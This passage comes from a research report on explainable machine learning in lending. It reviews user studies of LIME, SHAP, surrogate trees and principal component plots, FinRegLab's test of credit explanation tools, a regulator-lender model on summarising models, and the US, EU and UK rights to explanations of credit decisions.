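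These findings broadly agree with the older ones. People can usually read the numbers on a chart, but many draw conclusions that the numbers don't support. The new experiment adds good evidence that a short conversation can correct some of these errors, at least on a test taken soon afterwards.

### Reading trees and rules

Experiments with decision trees mostly test whether people can follow the tree itself. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011) noted that most research on predictive models concentrated on accuracy, and compared how easily people understand trees, lists of rules and tables of conditions.

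Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, compared a 31-node decision tree with a list of if-then rules, both surrogates for a random forest that predicted diabetes risk. The 46 participants, all graduate students with a background in machine learning, answered questions about the tree at least as accurately as questions about the list, although the tree was larger.

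The biggest reported difference came from a question about patients who take arthritis medication. With the tree, 91% of participants answered correctly, compared with 65% with the list, where they had to work out that only the first three rules were relevant. Each rule in the list applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, so the reader has to keep track of them, whereas a tree shows the relevant path directly. A second comparison, using a 15-node tree for a program that balances a pole, found no significant difference between the tree and a set of rules.

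The researchers also checked fidelity by comparing the correct answers for each surrogate with the forest's behaviour on four of the diabetes questions. The tree's answers matched on all four and the list's on three. This check is useful, but it gives little evidence about whether a loan officer could read a tree with hundreds of questions.

Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree also classed those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as at low risk of diabetes. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor recently and received advice that reduced their risk. The data fitted this idea, since similar patients who had not seen a doctor recently were at higher risk than those who had. Readers could see the pattern in the tree, but they needed medical knowledge to understand why it would be dangerous to conclude that these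 patients needed no further care.

### Reading principal component plots

No experiment appears to have tested whether non-specialists can learn how a model behaves from a principal component plot, so claims that such plots help officials or applicants oversee a model have no direct experimental support.

The closest experiment is *A Study on a User-Controlled Radial Tour for Variable Importance* (Spyrison, Cook and Marriott, 2023). Its 108 participants, recruited online, had to identify which variables separated two groups of points in simulated data. They used static principal component plots, an animation that moved between random views, and an interactive display in which they could increase or reduce one variable's contribution. They were much more accurate with the interactive display, and preferred it. In a static plot, readers have to work out a variable's role from its loadings,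 but in the interactive display they can remove the variable and see whether the groups merge. The data did not come from a model, so the experiment shows only how well people read the plots as descriptions of data.

*Interpretation of Dimensionally-reduced Crime Data* (Jäckle, Stoffel and colleagues, 2017) reached a more hopeful conclusion. A small group of police data analysts without training in advanced statistics had few difficulties interpreting a map of 1,000 crime reports, on which similar crimes appeared close together. The map used multidimensional scaling, a related method that tries to preserve the distances between cases. Unlike an applicant looking at a plot of a network's activations, the analysts knew the subject well and could click on any point to read the report behind it.

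Other research on similar plots gives reasons for caution. *Clustrophile* (2017) cites a study by Lewis and colleagues in which experts judged the quality of such plots consistently, while novices were highly inconsistent. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) reports that user studies are rare and that people tend to disregard what each method is designed to preserve. Even published research may overinterpret the plots. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) attributes some common ways of reading them to unclear guidelines. One of its examples is a business study that used outliers on a principal component plot to identify companies at risk of bankruptcy.

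### Whether laypeople know enough

Grote and Paulo argued in 2025 that laypeople cannot make real use of most explanations of algorithms. They say that interpreting an explanation correctly takes statistical literacy and knowledge of the subject, and that nobody can assume the people affected have both. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, restate the argument and look for ways around it.

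The experiments support much of this argument. Lay readers of SHAP charts often failed to recognise what the charts couldn't tell them, and the fungal nail infection example shows why subject knowledge matters. But the experiments also suggest that the skills required depend on the task. The online workers in Ribeiro and colleagues' study needed no statistics to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. The data scientists studied by Kaur and colleagues still missed planted faults, despite having far more training than most officials.

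Training is the most obvious remedy, and the chatbot experiment suggests that even a few minutes of targeted help can be worthwhile. Teaching the underlying method would take longer. In a student thesis on teaching principal component analysis to computer science students, Vlădăreanu describes the method as a typical challenge because it combines algebra, geometry and algorithmic thinking.

Simpler explanations are another possible remedy. Huang and Grote point out that children learn to reason about what would have happened otherwise sometime between the ages of five and twelve, so almost anyone should understand a sentence such as "a higher income would have led to approval". But they doubt that one such sentence is enough to contest a decision, because it is a poor way to find errors in the data or the calculation. They propose letting people query the model themselves a limited number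 of times, so an applicant could, for example, test a corrected debt figure. This requires no knowledge of statistics, but the applicant must already suspect that the recorded debt is wrong.

Experts can also act as intermediaries. Huang and Grote think it is right to rely on them to judge whether a model is reliable overall, much as the public relies on scientists to check each other's work. But to contest an individual decision, the person affected has to find the error. An adviser could help, but would need access to the applicant's data and preferably to the model. Discussion among laypeople might help too. *Better Together?* (2024) studies novices who consider explanations alone and in groups, and notes that in earlier research the format of an explanation had inconsistent effects on novices' understanding.

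### From the laboratory to a caseload

The evidence for the three techniques is uneven, and hardly any of it comes from officials doing their own work.

| Outcome | LIME and SHAP | Distilled trees | Principal component plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | LIME helped students with census records, but not clearly with film reviews | Students trained in machine learning could follow a small tree that matched its forest on the questions asked | No known test |
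| Noticing faults | Obvious faults became easier to see, but data scientists missed subtler ones | A physician could explain a suspicious branch | No known test |
| Making better decisions | Mixed results, with signs of over-reliance | Explanations based on rules sometimes increased over-reliance | No known test |
| Feeling that one understands | Ratings were a poor guide to usefulness | Not measured in the experiment on diabetes risk | People preferred an interactive display |

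Local explanations have the most evidence, but they aren't necessarily the best choice for every overseer. No experiment described here gave the same people a LIME chart, a distilled tree and a component plot for the same model, so the rows can't be used to rank the techniques.

Laboratory tasks also differ from an official's work. In the apartment experiment, the model made a large mistake on two of 12 cases. If a bank's model makes such a mistake once in 200 cases, an official may accept its decisions all day without seeing one, which could make the mistake harder to notice when it occurs. Participants in the chatbot experiment spent about 15 minutes on four applicants and a questionnaire. An official with 60 files to decide in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, including recording the decision.

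The apartment experiment also had lower stakes than a real loan decision. It paid a flat $2.50 however well people did, whereas a real applicant has a strong reason to study an explanation closely and a loan officer may have to answer for a bad decision. Loan officers also know more about lending than online volunteers do. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* cites Wang and Yin's finding that showing each feature's contribution worked better for people with some expertise in the task, so loan officers might do better than the laypeople in these experiments. They might also do worse if they are tired, or if overturning a decision means more paperwork than accepting it.

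## Explanations in lending and under the law

Many lenders already have to explain why they refuse applicants, and several companies sell software to help them do so. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports the main public test of such software. FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that studies financial technology, ran the test with researchers at Stanford's business school and published a first version of the report in 2022. Seven companies took part, and the researchers also tested free versions of LIME, SHAP and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among applicants and measures how much accuracy the model loses.

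### What a US refusal notice contains

US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The regulations discourage listing more than four reasons and do not prescribe a method for finding them. A notice need not say whether the applicant's figure was too high or too low. Lenders usually translate the model's features into standard phrases, such as "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

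A lender may compare the applicant with the average for all applicants, or with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. This choice can change the order of the reasons in the notice, even when the model and the applicant stay the same. When SHAP compares the toy lender's applicant at (4, 3) with all sixteen combinations of income and debt, income gets −1.22 and debt −0.97, so income is the first reason. The lowest passing score among the sixteen is 1, which belongs to (2, 1) and (6, 3). When SHAP compares the applicant with those two instead, income gets −0.25 and debt −1.75, so debt is the first reason.

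In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, reminded lenders that they must "validate the accuracy" of methods that approximate a complex model, but it did not say how. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting*, a summary of its policy work, still listed the qualities lenders should look for in an explanation method as one of the subjects regulators could give guidance on.

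### How the study tested the tools

Blattner and colleagues used credit bureau records of people who applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012 to train four models to predict serious default within two years. Two fairly simple models, a small neural network and a logistic regression (which turns a single weighted sum into a probability), used 44 features each. The other two, a larger neural network and an ensemble of trees, used all 652. The ensemble had an AUC of 0.871 and the logistic regression 0.820.

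For each of 3,000 refused applicants, the tools had to identify the four features that contributed most to the refusal. All the tools in this part of the study used SHAP or LIME, so these results provide no evidence about distilled trees or principal components.

The researchers use "fidelity" to mean how reliably a tool finds features that matter to a prediction, not how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's. They measured it with two tests. The first looks for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four features the tool named. If the model would approve that applicant, something else must have contributed to the refusal. In the toy lender, a tool that named only debt for (4, 3) would do badly on this test, because the lender approves two of the three other applicants with a debt of 30,000. The second test changes the four features in the applicant's favour and measures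 how far the predicted risk falls.

In the table, a good tool has a low figure for approved neighbours and a high figure for approvals after the change. "SHAP" here means the versions that chose the features that contributed most towards refusal.

| | Neighbours approved, complex models | Approved after the change, complex models | Neighbours approved, logistic regression | Approved after the change, logistic regression |
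|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Four random features | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

LIME did only slightly better than picking features at random on the complex models. It did much better on the logistic regression, where it also beat SHAP on the second test. This fits the proofs, in which LIME's strongest guarantees are for nearly linear models.

Part of LIME's poor result may come from how features were ranked. Two of the three LIME versions ranked them by the size of their effect and ignored the sign. If a long credit history lowered an applicant's predicted risk more than anything else affected it, such a version would give the long history as the main reason for refusal. A bank could avoid this mistake by keeping the sign, without changing its explanation method. SHAP did worse when its ranking ignored the sign. The published averages imply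 that about a fifth of its neighbours were then approved, compared with 4% for the versions that kept the sign. The study does not report results for each LIME version separately.

Nobody knew which four features were the right ones, so neither test compares the four features with a known answer. A feature that the model doesn't use can also score well on the neighbour test if it is common among people the model refuses for other reasons. The second test avoids this problem, because changing an unused feature doesn't change the prediction. SHAP's good results on both tests are therefore decent evidence that it finds relevant features, but not that it finds the most important ones.

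### Whether the tools agree

For applicants scored by the complex models, the four-feature lists from two SHAP tools that kept the sign of each feature's contribution had an average of 1.8 features in common. The lists from two LIME tools had only 0.3 in common. For the logistic regression, the averages were 2.4 for the SHAP tools and 1.1 for the LIME tools.

Blattner and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between good tools to overlapping features. One tool might list mortgage payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late, and a notice would probably describe both as mortgage delinquency. But when the researchers sorted the features into 14 such categories, agreement between the SHAP tools rose only from 1.8 to 2.3 out of four. It reached 3.1 when they sorted by type of loan, but with only four categories, even unrelated lists would often match.

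The researchers could not check the wording that an applicant would read. The credit bureau had hidden some feature names from the companies, so the companies could not translate their results into the usual phrases. An accurate list of features could still become a misleading notice when it is translated.

### From a reason to a way of getting approved

The companies also had to suggest changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. US law does not require this, but many applicants would find it more useful than a list of reasons.

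| Model | Average number of changes suggested | Applicants approved after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% |
| Ensemble of trees | 62 | 36% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% |

One tool found a way for 98% of applicants to be approved by the ensemble, but it suggested an average of 235 changes per person. Another found a way for every applicant to be approved by the logistic regression with only four changes, but about half of these were larger than any one-year change in the data. Some failures were reasonable, because the researchers chose refused applicants at random and many were probably far from the pass mark. For those people, the correct answer may be that they have no realistic way to qualify this year.

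For the complex models, the reasons for refusal and the suggested changes typically shared one feature, and for more than a third of applicants they shared none. They can differ because a past bankruptcy, for example, can be the main reason for a refusal but can't be changed. A bank that wants to give both therefore needs to produce them separately and label them clearly, especially since Blattner and colleagues found that different tools rarely suggested the same changes.

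### Finding a less discriminatory model

The study also covered fair lending. Under US law as the researchers described it in 2023, a lender could be liable for a model that disadvantaged a protected group if another model would meet the same business need with less harm. Lenders have traditionally looked for the features that contribute most to the gap between groups, then changed or removed them.

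Some tools identified these features well. The best ones combined how strongly a feature was associated with race or ethnicity and how much the model relied on it. However, removing the features they identified did little to narrow the gap and often made the model much less accurate. The gap probably persisted because the remaining features carry much of the same information.

Automated searches worked better. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022), a shorter paper on this part of the study, describes one that includes the gap in the model's training. The program optimises a weighted sum of predictive performance and equality between groups, and changing the weights produces a range of models for the lender to choose from. Another method tries many combinations of features and settings without using information about race or ethnicity, and a separate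 team then compares the results.

At an approval cutoff of 20% predicted risk, the original ensemble accepted about 56% of minority applicants and 78% of others, a ratio of 0.72, which is below the 0.8 that lenders often use as a benchmark. The fairest models from three automated methods accepted 10, 11 and 20 percentage points more minority applicants, which raised the ratio to between about 0.82 and 0.88. They also approved more people who went on to default. A supervisor can use SHAP to find out where a gap comes from, but the lender will probably have to train new models to reduce it.

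These were research models that had not gone through a bank's usual revisions, so the gaps in a bank's models may be smaller. The study also does not name the companies, so a lender cannot use it to choose between them.

### A regulator who can read only a summary

A regulator has to judge the whole model, often without being able to read it. Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, analyse this situation as a game. The lender builds a complex model f, and the regulator sees only a straight-line formula fitted to the model's predictions. This formula is a global surrogate that uses a few chosen features, x_S:

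summary of f = argmin over β of the average of (f(x) − x_S·β)²

Here β is the list of weights. The regulator decides which weights the summary must have, and the lender may use any model whose summary has them. If the lender wants the most accurate predictions it can get, the result is

lender's model = x_S·β + r(x)

The regulator controls the first part but has no influence over the remainder, r(x), which is the part of the lender's preferred model that the summary leaves out.

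The choice of features for the summary therefore matters. In an example from the paper, a credit model uses past defaults and whether the applicant has a credit line secured on their home. The credit line is a good sign in a healthy economy and a bad one in a downturn. The lender cares about the average over both, while the regulator worries about the downturn. Suppose half of applicants have a past default, 30% have a credit line, and the two features have equally large effects. Past default has a variance of 0.25 and the credit line 0.21, so a summary chosen to capture as much of the model as possible will show past default and omit the credit line. But the lender and the regulator agree about past defaults, and the regulator needs to see the weight on the credit line. Leading principal components can mislead a supervisor in much the same way.

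Blattner, Nelson and Spiess prove that the best summary uses the features that best predict the difference between the lender's preferred model and the regulator's. If the regulator is concerned about a gap between groups, these are the features that best predict group membership, even if they do little to predict repayment. The researchers also show that, in their setting, a regulator should allow a complex model instead of insisting on a simple one if the disagreement with the lender is easier to summarise than the regulator's own preferred model.

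The test used about 300,000 credit files with 518 features, and summaries of five features. The first column of figures is the difference in approval rates between majority and minority applicants, in percentage points.

| Lender's model | Approval gap | Average score gap | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, unrestricted | 4.5 | 0.101 | 0.093 |
| Simple, five features | 1.8 | 0.062 | 0.110 |
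| Complex, average summary restricted | 0.9 | 0.046 | 0.103 |
| Complex, targeted summary restricted | under 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.103 |

Compared with the average summary, the targeted summary almost eliminated the approval gap with practically no loss of accuracy. But the approval gap depends on the cut-off, here an 85% predicted chance of repayment. The gap in average scores fell only from 0.046 to 0.040, so the advantage of targeting is real but smaller by this measure. The simple model, a regression on five features, is also a weak competitor, since the readable models that Rudin recommends can be much more accurate.

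The regulator in this game also knows how features and repayment are related in the population, and it can work out which model it would prefer. A real supervisor rarely knows this much, but can still ask for a summary that addresses a specific concern. For example, a tree distilled for overall fidelity might leave out the features behind a gap between groups, so the supervisor could ask for a surrogate built around those features.

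A summary is also only one possible check. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2025) distinguishes scrutiny before a model is trained, between training and use, and once the model is in use. Checks at the last stage can draw on real outcomes, such as who defaulted, but by then the lender has already made decisions about people.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

The Austrian dispute described at the start of this report was about a phone contract worth €10 a month, according to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*. The scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria made the credit assessment, and the customer's attempts to find out how the company reached its result led to the judgment of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22.

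The EU court held that people in this position can ask the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The explanation must be concise and intelligible. The IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator, notes that it must let people understand which of their personal data the company used. The company does not have to disclose its algorithm. If it claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

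The Court of Justice of the European Union also suggested that a company could tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. A bank can find this out by querying its model directly, without a surrogate, as in the earlier example of a debt of 26,000.

The word "actually" is a problem for surrogates because LIME's formula and a distilled tree are different procedures from the one the bank applied. They can help describe the bank's procedure if they match it closely for the person concerned, but a bank that presents a distilled tree as its decision process is describing that process falsely. Converting the model exactly into a tree avoids this problem, though the tree may be far too large to understand. Principal components do not describe a decision. If the model takes them as inputs, the bank has to translate them back into the original features before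 the applicant can tell which data it used.

The case is good evidence that people want explanations, since this customer went to court over a small monthly contract. The EU court interpreted the law without comparing any explanation with the scoring model, so the case does not show whether an explanation was true. A refusal notice has the same limitation, because it records what the lender told the applicant, not how the model reached its result. The procedure for trade secrets could lead to better evidence if the authority receives the model itself and not just a description. The authority could then rerun the application and check whether the stated reasons hold.

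Freiesleben and colleagues consider some evidence strong enough to overturn a decision, such as proof that the bank used incorrect data. They argue that EU data protection law already gives people some rights to this evidence. Such evidence may help an applicant more than a LIME chart would.

### Other rights in the EU and the UK

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides for explanations of decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. When adopted in 2024, the Act set a starting date of 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. The EU's new consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives people the right to an explanation and a human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess them. In the UK, rules on significant decisions made without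 meaningful human involvement have been in force since February 2026 under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

| Rule | What the person can ask for | Technique that could help | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | The procedure and principles actually applied | LIME or SHAP, to show which data counted | A surrogate is not the procedure applied |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role in the decision, and the decision's main elements | LIME or SHAP, for the main elements | They do not show how staff used the score |
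| EU consumer credit directive | The logic and risks of the automated processing, and a human review | A distilled tree for the general logic, a local surrogate for the case | The tree may be wrong about refusals |
| UK rules | Information about the decision, human intervention and a chance to contest it | A local surrogate, for the person reviewing the case | It does not establish that the decision was wrong |
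| US refusal notices | The principal reasons | SHAP, ranked by contribution to the refusal | The reasons depend on the comparison group |

Principal components are not in the table because they do not explain individual decisions, though a bank might use them to choose unusual applications for human review.

Article 86 requires more than any explanation of a model can provide. Suppose the bank's official sometimes overrules the toy lender's score of −1. LIME can show how the score depends on debt, but the applicant also needs to know what the official did with the score, and only the bank's records and staff can provide that information.

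How much the rights to human review help an applicant depends on the reviewer. A reviewer who receives a LIME chart may accept the model's answer, as people sometimes did in the experiments with readers. Reviewers are much better placed to find a mistake if they can correct the recorded debt, run the model again and overrule it, especially if the bank also passes on any new facts from the applicant.

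### UK guidance on surrogates

In 2020, the UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre, published guidance on explaining AI decisions. The Commissioner's Office put the guidance under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025, so it may not reflect the new rules.

The guidance says that surrogates such as decision trees and rule lists can help reveal bias and other faults. It warns, however, that they often miss curved relationships and interactions between features, and that a surrogate simple enough to read may be too simple to represent the original model. It also warns that there is no settled way to define the neighbourhood in LIME, and that small changes in its size can produce very different explanations. The toy lender's slope for debt, which moved from −2.2 to −3.0 as the neighbourhood narrowed, is a mild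 example.

The guidance suggests using R² to check a surrogate's fidelity. This is a sensible minimum, though a high R² can still mislead, as Eshbaugh's insurance example showed. A bank that reports R² should also state which applicants it used and give a separate figure for those near the cut-off, where a small error can turn an approval into a refusal.
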